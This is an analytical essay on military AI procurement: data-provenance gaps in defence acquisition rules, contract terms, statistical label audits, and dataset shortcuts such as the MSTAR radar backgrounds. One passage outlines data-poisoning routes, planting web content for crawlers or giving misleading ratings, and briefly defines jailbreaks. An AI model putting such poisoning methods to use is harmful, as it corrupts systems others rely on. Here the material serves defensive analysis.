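Officials in a project office mostly ask for what their rules require. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the rules around the Software Acquisition Pathway, the main procedure by which the US Department of Defense acquires software. They invented two programmes and worked out which planning documents each would have to produce and what the rules required those documents to contain. One was an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. The flight planner served as a control, because vagueness in the rules that affected both programmes would be a general fault and have little to do with AI.

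Lugo and Davis divided the planning into five topics and gave the rules one of three codes on each. "Explicit" meant that the rules set a direct requirement, such as a named responsibility, a trigger for a decision or specific content for a document. "Partial" meant relevant guidance that was too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" meant no meaningful guidance.

| Topic | Code for the targeting system | What the rules leave open |
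|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Training-data provenance, labelling thresholds, dataset versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the office also finds and uses separate guidance on testing AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Maintenance after delivery | Partial | When declining performance should trigger retraining or new approval |
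| Human oversight | Partial | Where in the process someone must check it |

The programme office has to write a protection plan to guard data against theft, an intellectual property strategy to secure the right to use the data, and a data strategy to apply general principles such as trustworthiness. Lugo and Davis found that the rules do not clearly require any of these documents to define the provenance of training data, a quality threshold for labels or a system for tracking dataset versions. An office could therefore follow every rule and still have data whose labels nobody can explain. Lugo and Davis warn that retraining the system might then become infeasible.

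The gap would also make accidents harder to investigate. If the targeting system picked the wrong target, the office might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned data, a compromised model or an untrusted component from another supplier. Ordinary version control was enough for the flight planner because it uses weather reports and airspace restrictions, which have designated owners and regular updates.

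A single analyst with acquisition experience assigned these codes, so Lugo and Davis report no measure of agreement between coders. They also studied only the written rules for the planning stage, not real contracts. A capable office can ask for provenance without a rule requiring it, but less experienced offices may not know what to ask for and will probably accept whatever the contractor proposes. Lugo and Davis suggest adding an "AI Data Annex" to the data strategy that states expectations for training and test datasets. That seems an easy fix, although somebody would still have to check the supplier's answers.

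Procurement in other countries raises similar problems. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on policy documents and interviews with officials and experts. It says little about training data specifically but discusses information from suppliers at length. It argues that forces should write testable requirements before inviting bids, because adding safeguards later is difficult, and that the contract should specify what the supplier must deliver and prove. It also calls on states to publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing methods. Publishing these expectations would help forces obtain records of origin, because every bidder would have to include the cost of the records in its price and careful bidders would no longer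 look overpriced.

Goussac and Boulanin argue that states cannot simply accept suppliers' assurances and need their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. The British Ministry of Defence, for example, launched the AI Model Arena as a pilot in November 2025 to test models against its own benchmarks. Such testing can show that a model performs badly in certain conditions, but it does not establish where the training data came from.

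Pressure to buy quickly makes it harder to ask sellers about origin. Goussac and Boulanin describe Ukraine's Brave1 market, where military units choose from more than 1,000 products and buy them directly. A unit that orders a drone from a catalogue doesn't negotiate with the seller, so somebody has to ask about the drone's training data before it is listed. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

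### The case for a traceability mandate

Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to require traceability for every military AI system. They define it as tracking and documenting everything that goes into a system during its development and manufacture, and point out that armed forces already expect this of safety-critical equipment. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so they count both the data and the people who prepared the data as part of the system. Commercial foundation models fail this requirement because they draw on unknown web sources and on workers the buyer cannot identify. An adversary could plant material where a developer's web crawler will collect it, or get a job rating a model's answers and give misleading scores. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that forces may have to keep military AI separate from commercial foundation models.

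Their description of commercial models is convincing, and the disclosure scores published a year later support it. But they expect too much of traceability when they write that it can "guarantee that no aspect of the development pipeline is compromised". A complete record, like a dataset's history, would show who was involved but not whether they were honest. Several of the attacks they discuss would also work on a model with perfectly documented data. One is the jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. They acknowledge that models built only for military use would still make errors and could leak their training data.

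They also leave open which records would satisfy the mandate. A contractor could reasonably record who took each of 200,000 winter photographs. Recording who wrote every page in a web-scale text collection would probably be impossible, so a strict mandate would exclude nearly all of today's commercial foundation models. Khlaaf and colleagues might accept that result, since they think these models may be impossible to make secure enough for military deployment.

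Some American defence officials share these security concerns. Khlaaf and colleagues quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". But the US defence department has since introduced commercial generative AI through a platform called GenAI.mil, and in January 2026 the US Secretary of War ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. GenAI.mil is closer to office software than to a targeting system, so using it is compatible with Rathbun's advice. The January order is harder to reconcile with a mandate that would rule out most available models.

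Vendors mainly argue about speed. According to Goussac and Boulanin, companies complain that heavy procedures discourage technology firms from working with armed forces and slow down updates. Representatives of the defence technology firms Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. The concern is serious, because delays caused by a mandate could do great harm in a war, but it does not address the claim that nobody outside the developer knows where the data came from.

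### Questions and contract terms

Without a mandate, a force has to negotiate. For a dataset, it can start by asking for a datasheet. A model needs further questions, most of which can be adapted from the indicators that Wan and colleagues use:

- What are the five largest sources of each kind of training data?
- Which other models did the developer build on or learn from?
- Which firms employed the people who labelled data or rated answers, and what instructions did those people receive?
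- What did the developer filter out, and how?
- Could the training data include the examples that the force plans to use as a test?
- Will the developer train future models on what the force's users type in?

The final question is meant to protect the force's own secrets. Khlaaf and colleagues quote Craig Martell, of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, who compared entering information into a publicly accessible AI tool to releasing it to the public.

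Answers are worth more when the seller has something to lose by giving false ones. A buyer could ask for terms like these:

| Term | Possible wording | Cost | Leverage problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin statement | For each source of more than 1 percent of the files, the seller states who collected them, when, how and why, or writes "unknown". | The seller has to search old records and will charge for it. | A broker fears losing its sources to the buyer, and a large developer can do without the sale. |
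| Audit access | An independent auditor may inspect purchase records, labelling instructions and filtering software. | Auditors need technical skill and perhaps security clearance. | Subcontractors abroad may refuse to let the auditor in. |
| Sample rights | The buyer picks 200 files at random, and the seller produces the record of origin for each. | The cost is modest for a dataset and higher for a model. | A model developer may have no records for single files, or refuse to show any. |
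| Notice of changes | The seller gives 30 days' notice before changing the data, the model or a labelling firm, and keeps the old version available. | The force has to test again after each change. | A developer that runs one model for all its customers may not keep an old version for one of them. |
| Remedies | If an origin statement proves false, the seller replaces the data, pays for retraining or refunds the price. | The seller adds the risk to its price. | A small broker may be unable to pay, and the force may already depend on the system. |

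The option to answer "unknown" in the origin statement matters because a seller who would lose the contract for admitting a gap has a reason to invent an answer. The 1 percent threshold saves work, but in a dataset of 200,000 photographs, a source could supply 1,999 of them without appearing in the statement.

An independent auditor can partly overcome trade secrecy by checking the broker's purchase records and confirming to the army that they exist and match the files, without naming the insurer. The army would then have to trust the auditor, and would still not know the insurer's original purpose for the data unless the auditor may report that too. The army's contract binds only the contractor, so its terms bind the broker and the labelling company only if the contractor writes them into its own agreements.

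Random sampling is probably the most efficient way to check a dataset's records of origin. If 2 percent of the photographs in a dataset have no record, a random sample of 200 has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If the seller produces a record for all 200, the buyer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of the photographs lack one. These calculations do not hold if the seller chooses the sample. They also assume that the records are genuine, so the auditor should contact a few of the original collectors to confirm them.

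Notice of changes matters most for models that the seller runs as a service, because the seller can replace the model without delivering anything. Lugo and Davis warn that an office may treat a new version of a model as a routine software update and skip the checks that the new version needs. They cite a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that supports contract terms requiring a new version to meet performance standards before deployment. The memorandum also recommends test data that the agency controls. These protections are useful when a developer refuses to disclose anything about its training data, because the force can apply them without the developer's records.

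A force has the most leverage before it signs, while several bidders still want the contract. It could give points for records of origin when it compares bids, or join with allied forces to make a larger order. Both are more likely to persuade a data broker than a developer with millions of other customers. If the developer of the best model still refuses to provide records, the force can choose a more open competitor, which may have a weaker model, or buy the best one and budget for extra testing.

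Contract remedies are weakest for the most serious harms. A refund does not undo a strike on the wrong vehicle, and a developer that has promised to retrain a foundation model may prefer to pay damages instead. A more realistic term lets the force stop using the model at once, go back to an earlier version and recover the cost of switching. The force can use that right only if it has an earlier version or another system that it has already tested.

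## Checking labels and contents by inspection

A verifier can find many faults in the delivered files alone, even if the seller refuses to answer any question about their origin. For example, the army's 200,000 winter photographs come with a table of labels that its analysts can check against the pictures. They can do the same for a contractor's fine-tuning data and for any test set, but not for a foundation model's undisclosed training data.

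### Faults that software can find

A short program can open every file to check for damage, list photographs without labels, and find labels that are not on the agreed list. *A2A-UAV* (2026), which presents a collection of images of drones in flight, describes typical repairs: removing unreadable images and duplicate records, correcting boxes that ran past the edge of the picture, and replacing labels that were not among the 15 permitted ones. Lam and colleagues made similar checks on xView and also looked for empty tiles and outlines that were not upright rectangles.

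Duplicates take more work to check. A program can find exact copies by their digital fingerprints, but a resized copy has a different fingerprint, so someone has to review pairs that look alike. The search should compare the training set with the test set, since shared photographs would inflate the test score. Copies can also expose contradictory labels. If one copy of a vehicle photograph is labelled "tank" and another "tractor", at least one label is wrong, but the program cannot determine which. Two classes can also share a name. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) points out that ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

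A dataset can pass all these checks and still have wrong labels. In A2A-UAV, each drone's identity came from the flight log for the recording session. If a log had listed the wrong drone, every label from that session would have been wrong despite being on the permitted list and having a neat bounding box.

### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

To find errors like these, someone has to look at the pictures. The verifier can draw 400 photographs at random, ask analysts to label them afresh, and compare the results with the seller's labels. If 24 of the seller's labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate p is 24/400, or 6 percent. For a sample of n labels, the usual 95 percent interval is

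p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives about 3.7 to 8.3 percent. (Wilson's interval, which is more accurate when errors are few, gives about 4.1 to 8.8 percent.) The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 400 labels serve as well for 200,000 photographs as for 20,000. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels.

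If the analysts find no errors in 300 labels, the verifier can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The reasoning is the same as for missing records of origin.

The analysts should not see the seller's labels while they work. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, the suggestion raised support for the suggested class by about 17 percentage points. It had no such effect for street scenes in KITTI, a dataset for self-driving cars, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart than kitchen utensils.

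The analysts should also be independent of the seller. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) suggests questions for US Navy programmes, including whether an outside source will review the training and test data.

### Errors that a random sample misses

Suppose that 0.2 percent of the winter photographs, or 400 of the 200,000, show rocket launchers. A random sample of 400 will contain no launchers about 45 percent of the time (0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45), and the analysts would learn very little about the class from one or two. They could instead check every photograph labelled "rocket launcher". They would then find the lorries mislabelled as launchers, but not the launchers mislabelled as lorries, which are among the many thousands of lorry photographs.

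An average can also hide one bad supplier. Suppose a contractor supplied 5 percent of the labels and got 40 percent of them wrong. Those errors add only two percentage points to the overall error rate (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). If the overall rate is 6 percent, the other contractors' rate is about 4 percent, and the overall rate does not look alarming.

Checking 20 labels from each contractor would probably expose the bad one. Its 20 labels would contain about eight errors on average, and at least four about 98 percent of the time. A contractor with a 4 percent error rate would have four or more errors less than 1 percent of the time. With 20 contractors of equal size, this takes 400 checks, the same number as in the original sample. The original sample would already have contained about 20 of the bad contractor's labels, but the analysts could not have identified them without a record of who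 labelled what. The army may not have such a record if the labelling company passed half of the work to a subcontractor.

Relabelling cannot show which pictures a dataset lacks, and a random sample will probably miss a few dozen photographs that a saboteur has altered, so these two problems need other methods.

### What the labeller was told to do

An analyst can only judge a label against a rule. If the labellers were told to call any vehicle in military paint a "military vehicle", they were right to give that label to a farmer's old lorry in military green. Analysts who count only vehicles in military service will mark the same label as an error. Their error rate of 6 percent still measures how far the dataset differs from the force's own definition, but they cannot tell from it whether the labellers were careless or followed another rule. The remedies differ, because careless mistakes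 have to be found one by one, while a different rule may mean relabelling a whole class.

Analysts can check the label "person carrying a rifle" by looking at a photograph, but "combatant" is harder to check because the photograph may not contain the answer. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The CIGI paper by Afina and Grand-Clément quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which defines direct participation as acts intended to support one side by directly harming the other. A photograph of a man with a rifle usually doesn't show what he is doing with it or for whom. To check "combatant", analysts would need to know what evidence the labellers had and what they were told to infer from it.

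One solution is to replace a difficult label with simpler questions. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) split "Is the object a pedestrian?" into whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and put each question to 11 people. Using the single question was cheapest but introduced several hundred new errors, and they found that low-quality relabelling created more errors than it removed. A force that assigns relabelling to whoever is available could easily make its dataset worse.

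Agreement between labellers, which sellers may offer as proof of quality, does not show that the labels are correct. Two people who both judge by paint will both label the farmer's lorry "military", and both will be wrong if the label is supposed to mean military service. Agreement can also be high by chance when one class is much more common than the others. Two labellers who each assign "civilian" to a random 95 percent of the pictures, without looking, will agree on about 90 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905). Northcutt and colleagues found that even when all five reviewers agreed on a correction, it was sometimes wrong.

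Disagreement is more informative because it often points to a vague instruction or a difficult picture. In the same study, experts who spent about 13 times as long on each ImageNet picture as crowd workers still agreed at first on only 77 percent of the pictures. A better test of a labeller is to mix in pictures with known answers, as *BMD-45* (2026) did for a traffic-camera dataset. Whoever writes those answers must use the rule that the force wants.

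### What audits of labels have found

Northcutt and colleagues used software to choose which labels people should check. For each example, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of each class, and they flagged the label if the model gave another class a high enough probability. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged label, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Across ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio, the average error rate was at least 3.3 percent. It was about 6 percent for ImageNet, where the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels.

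These are minimum figures, because the crowd workers checked only labels suspected of being wrong. When experts reviewed other ImageNet pictures, they found fault with 16 percent of the labels, which would bring the total to nearly 20 percent. But in more than half of those cases, both the original label and the model's alternative fitted the picture. The choice between 6 and 20 percent depends on whether an incomplete label counts as an error.

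Labels for object detection can be wrong in more ways, because the labeller has to find each object and draw a box around it. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four standard datasets. Some annotators marked every object they could see, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. The table gives the number of labelled objects before and after relabelling, and two detectors' scores on the old and new labels. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the objects, places its boxes accurately and raises few false alarms.

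| Dataset | Labelled objects | YOLOv8-L score | Grounding DINO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 → 51,487 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 56.9 → 52.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 → 34,262 | 74.4 → 67.4 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| KITTI | 39,597 → 63,348 | 74.7 → 26.7 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 → 65,856 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 34.2 → 43.8 |

YOLOv8-L's large drop on KITTI is partly because the labelling rule changed. KITTI's makers had marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects in them unlabelled, while the new annotators labelled everything visible. YOLOv8-L had been fitted to the old labels. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, probably gained because some detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects. A seller could truthfully report a score of 74.7 for a detector that scores 26.7 under the buyer's labelling rule.

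Penquitt and colleagues conclude that model rankings stayed largely stable. That is roughly true for COCO and Pascal VOC, but Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six detectors to first on KITTI. *RePOPE* (2025) also reports large changes in ranking after corrections to a test that uses COCO images to measure whether models report objects that are not there. A buyer choosing between two models should therefore not assume that label errors affect both equally.

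Most of the errors were omissions. In COCO, Penquitt and colleagues counted 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and only 254 wrong classes, so analysts who reviewed only the existing boxes would have missed most of the errors. The number of missing boxes fell to 2,685 when the count excluded objects less than 40 pixels high and those the annotators were less sure about. This is worrying for satellite imagery, where many vehicles are tiny. The smallest objects in xView are about 10 pixels long.

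*SULAND v2* (2026) reports an audit of landmine images from drones and ground robots, a case closer to military use. Reviewers checked the images twice, with the published bounding boxes drawn on top, and sorted the faults into seven types. Some visible mines had no box, often because the labelling of a video began too late. The reviewers found so many faults that they relabelled the whole dataset by hand.

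Software can reduce the work of inspection, but it misses many errors. On COCO, the best automatic method that Penquitt and colleagues tried in 2026 found about half of the errors, and only 38 percent of the errors it flagged were real. In the earlier study of KITTI pedestrians, automatic methods missed up to 66 percent of the errors. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports that another method was more accurate when more labels were wrong, so it is least useful on a fairly clean dataset. These methods are good for deciding where to look first, but the error rate should be estimated from a random sample.

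### Random and systematic errors

An error rate of 6 percent may do little harm, because models can learn from very bad labels if the mistakes are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a model on handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The model still identified over 90 percent of the test digits. For any given digit, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because about 10 of the random labels happened to be right, while each of the nine wrong digits also received about 10. The correct label was therefore still the most common, and the mistakes roughly cancelled out.

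Theory supports this result. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with enough data, certain networks can learn the best possible classifier despite label errors spread evenly across the classes, as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K for K classes. For trucks, tanks and buses, that limit is two-thirds. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that, with two classes, random errors in the test labels still leave the better of two models ahead on average. If 20 percent of test labels are flipped at random, a model that is right 95 percent of the time will match 77 percent of them, and one that is right 90 percent of the time will match 74 percent. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so the tester needs more examples to detect it.

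This tolerance depends on having enough correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 percent accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty. A class with only 400 photographs has much less room for error. They also found that errors favouring particular classes did little harm, but only while the correct label remained the most likely.

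Systematic labelling errors can mislead a model even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose a sample of 400 photographs includes 15 of tractors, 12 of which are labelled "tank". Those 12 errors are only 3 percent of the sample, but a model trained on the dataset will probably learn that tractors are tanks. More data from the same labellers will reinforce the mistake.

In experiments, systematic label errors harm models more than random ones, though the size of the difference varies. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a text classifier that lost 3.4 points of accuracy when 20 percent of its training labels were wrong at random, and 7.4 points when the errors swapped easily confused classes. Each figure comes from a single run. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes a much harsher test on small photographs, with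 one wrong label for every correct one. Accuracy was 85 percent with random errors and 41 percent with systematic ones. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) reports the same tendency for models that outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images.

Real label errors are often systematic. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors they confirmed followed a pattern, and that powerful models had learned to repeat them. On the ImageNet pictures whose labels could be corrected, the model ranked first of 34 under the original labels fell to 29th after correction, and the last-ranked model rose to first. Rankings on the full test set barely changed, because these pictures were a small part of it.

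*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes models whose measured accuracy stayed high while their true performance fell, because the test labels contained the same systematic errors as the training labels. A force that can relabel only part of its data should therefore start with the test set, as Northcutt and colleagues also suggest. Its analysts should work from the force's own written instruction. They should record each error by true class, given label and, where known, labeller, because a count of 24 errors would not show that most of the tractors were labelled as tanks.

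## Testing whether the data fit the place of use

A dataset whose labels are all correct can still suit a task badly if it shows the wrong mixture of vehicles, places or seasons. For example, most of the army's 200,000 winter photographs might come from two towns, and analysts who relabelled them might never notice. To check whether the data fit the place of use, a verifier has to know how the photographs were chosen or gather new evidence there.

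### Why nobody can recover the selection rule from the data

Selection bias is hard to detect for a mathematical reason. Let x be a kind of case, such as an armed pickup truck in a desert. P(x) is the share of that kind among all trucks in the place of use, and s(x) is the probability that a truck of that kind ends up in the dataset. The share of kind x in the dataset is then

D(x) = P(x)s(x) / Σ P(y)s(y)

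where the sum runs over every kind y, so that the shares add up to 1. A verifier can count D(x) but knows neither P(x) nor s(x), and many combinations of the two give the same result. In fact, for any P that includes every kind found in the dataset, a selection rule with s(x) proportional to D(x)/P(x) would have produced exactly the same D.

If half the trucks in a dataset are armed, the collector may have photographed trucks at random in a country where half are armed, or only 2 percent may be armed and the collector was 49 times as likely to keep a picture of an armed truck as of an unarmed one (0.02 × 49 = 0.98, which equals the unarmed share). Common sense favours the second explanation, but it is less help in estimating, for example, how many armed trucks operate in woodland. More photographs from the same collector would only measure D more precisely.

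A held-out test set can misrepresent the place of use just as the training data can, because developers draw it at random from the same dataset. Let D(x) and P(x) be the shares of kind x in the dataset and in the place of use, and let a(x) be the model's accuracy on that kind. The test estimates Σ D(x)a(x), but the force wants to know Σ P(x)a(x). The two can differ greatly when the model does well on kinds common in the dataset and badly on kinds common in the place of use.

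### A worked example with armed trucks

In a hypothetical dataset, half of the pickup trucks are armed. The pictures of armed trucks come mainly from news coverage of a desert war, so 90 percent show desert. The pictures of unarmed trucks come mainly from sales advertisements, and only 5 percent show desert. Where the force will use the classifier, 2 percent of trucks are armed. In that area, 50 percent of armed trucks and 30 percent of unarmed trucks are in desert.

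The table gives the results for a model that ignores the truck and raises an alarm whenever the background is desert.

| Kind of truck | Among 1,000 held-out photographs | Among 10,000 trucks in the place of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, in desert | 450 | 100 | Correct alarm |
| Armed, elsewhere | 50 | 100 | Missed |
| Unarmed, in desert | 25 | 2,940 | False alarm |
| Unarmed, elsewhere | 475 | 6,860 | Correctly ignored |

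On the held-out photographs, the model is right 925 times out of 1,000, and 95 percent of its alarms are correct. In the place of use, 100 of its 3,040 alarms are correct, or about 3.3 percent, and it misses half of the armed trucks.

Part of the collapse comes from armed trucks being rare. If the backgrounds had stayed as they were in the dataset and only the share of armed trucks had fallen to 2 percent, 180 of 670 alarms, or 27 percent, would have been correct. The rest of the collapse comes from the difference in backgrounds.

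Engineers call the desert background a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the world. Training encourages shortcuts because it uses any feature that reduces the model's errors on the training data. A mounted gun may fill a few dozen pixels, while desert fills most of the picture.

A force that knew the selection rule could have predicted the failure. In this example, an armed truck in desert was about 530 times as likely to enter the dataset as an unarmed truck in desert. If the collector had recorded such rates for all four kinds, the verifier could divide the number of test photographs of each kind by that kind's rate, recover the proportions in the place of use, and arrive at 3.3 percent without taking new photographs. Collectors rarely record these rates, and even xView's careful makers did not report how many candidate sites they rejected. The correction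 also fails for any kind that the collector never kept, because there are no photographs to reweight.

### Background shortcuts in the MSTAR radar images

Radar researchers have known for two decades of a real shortcut like this in MSTAR, a public dataset that American defence agencies collected in the 1990s. It contains images of ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft combines many echoes into one detailed picture, even at night or through cloud. More than half of the studies on recognising targets in such images still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

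In the standard MSTAR test, developers train a network on radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks score about 99 percent. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined how much of that score depends on the vehicle by training networks on whole images, on images with a large square around the vehicle blacked out, or on the square alone. Blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image left only a border of background 16 pixels wide. Networks trained on these borders still identified 73.3 percent of the vehicles, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

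The background therefore contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but a network trained on whole images might not use it. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole images and hid parts of the images only during testing. Accuracy fell from 98 percent to 27 percent when they hid the vehicle, and to 33 percent when they hid the background, so the network needed both. Accuracy varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised 99 percent of the ZSU anti-aircraft guns from the vehicle alone, but only 6 percent of the BTR-70 personnel carriers. It recognised 70 percent of the BTR-70s from the background alone.

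The blacked-out areas may have caused some of this fall, since the network's training images had none. Belloni and colleagues also point out that radar signals can bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the background may contain some real information about the vehicle. These echoes probably explain little of Shaya's result. His networks scored 74.9 percent with a 64-pixel square blacked out and almost as much with a 96-pixel square, so the useful information was not confined to the ground next to the vehicle.

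*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each part of the image contributed to the score for the correct vehicle. It used the Shapley value, which is the average change in score from adding a part, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Across eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98 percent, the background's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. A buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on the background.

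Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the ratio between the vehicle's brightness and the background's, which differed from one vehicle to another in similar ways in the training and test images. MSTAR's scenes are all flat grassland, but radar echoes vary with the height, density and moisture of the vegetation. When Li and colleagues evened out the ratios, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger ones still used its texture, so removing one known shortcut can leave another in place.

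Nobody outside the original project seems able to explain fully how the shortcut arose. Liu and colleagues observe that most of the public images come from one location, but Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the pattern are not public. Researchers could find the fault without those details, but they would need them to know whether the same team's other collections have it too.

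### What happens when the place or the angle changes

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, made ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They had a contractor fly radar on drones over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory area, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. Each image comes with a record of its scene and the radar's settings, so the images can be separated by scene. In one official test, networks are trained on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on the other three. The table gives Shaya's results on both datasets. Guessing at random among the 40 types in ATRNet-STAR would score 2.5 percent.

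| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the two training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% |
| ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, networks given only the vehicle did eight points better than networks given the whole image, because the background, which had helped in the training scenes, was now misleading.

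The fall from 96.8 to 22.8 percent may slightly exaggerate the effect of the scene. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, as Shaya warns, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and the test set. The standard ATRNet-STAR test is a random split, and the held-out images from the training scenes probably have the same problem. A better method is to keep whole places, days or vehicles out of training. Developers can do this only if they have records of where and when each image was taken and which vehicle it shows.

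Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images, but it did not solve the problem. SARATR-X scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images, the same as the ordinary network, but 79.2 percent with the vehicle removed, about six points more than the ordinary network. The standard score did not show this extra reliance on the background. SARATR-X reached only 16.8 percent in the new ATRNet-STAR scenes. This does not make it the worse model in general, because it scored slightly higher than the same kind of ordinary network in Liu and colleagues' official results.

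Accuracy also depends on the radar's viewing angle. In another experiment, Shaya trained every network on 230 images of each vehicle type but varied the radar's downward angle in those images. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71 percent at 45 degrees, while one trained on images divided among 15, 30 and 60 degrees scored 67 percent. A dataset advertised as having images "from many angles" may therefore be less useful than one with many images near the angle at which the radar will be used.

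Models that use ordinary overhead photographs have similar difficulties. *OVerSeeC* (2026), on planning routes from satellite images, reports that models with a fixed list of classes missed even familiar classes when region, weather or lighting changed the appearance of the ground. The developers' system, which uses a foundation model trained to link images with words, performed better. Broad training data of mixed origin may therefore help with unfamiliar places, although the developers ran the comparison themselves, and it tested terrain rather than vehicles.

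For some tasks, researchers have only just begun to measure how place affects a model's performance. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) presents 4,500 human-checked outlines of shadows in aerial images and a procedure for testing models on places they were not trained on. The largest earlier human-checked collection had 514 images and was not divided by city, so a developer could not use it as supplied to compare performance between cities.

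### The thermometer that Google's software labelled a gun

Testers can also look for a shortcut by changing only one feature of a picture. AlgorithmWatch did this in April 2020, when it tested Google Vision Cloud on a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand was enough to change the label from "gun" to "monocular". The thermometer had not changed, so the colour of the hand must have affected the result.

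Google apologised, and within three days the service no longer gave the "gun" label. The company said it had adjusted its confidence scores, which measure how sure the model is of a label, to identify firearms more accurately. It did not mention changing the training data. If Google only raised the score required for the label, the model could still have associated skin colour with guns, but at scores too low to produce the label, and the service would probably have missed more real guns.

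Google also said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images and thought the service might be inaccurate but not statistically biased. AlgorithmWatch suspected that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, but it could not inspect the data.

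A single pair of pictures can show that skin colour sometimes changes the label, but measuring how often takes many more. For example, if the service wrongly labelled objects as guns in 8 percent of pictures with dark-skinned hands and 4 percent with light-skinned hands, testers would need about 550 pictures of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The episode is evidence about Google's 2020 service, not its current models.

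### Bias that affects particular groups of people

Errors like these put some people at more risk than others. Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI background paper *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of bias. In the neutral sense, a system is biased if it favours some environment or feature. For example, a self-driving car trained in London works best in London. This kind of bias can be desirable. In the other sense, a system is biased if it treats certain groups of people unfairly, which is mostly what states mean when they raise the issue in talks on military AI.

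Selection bias can make training data a poor fit for the place of use. In one of Blanchard and Bruun's examples, developers treat Western architecture as typical of all civilian buildings, so a system meant to recognise protected buildings learns what Western churches look like. Even if every photograph is labelled correctly, the system might miss churches in another region.

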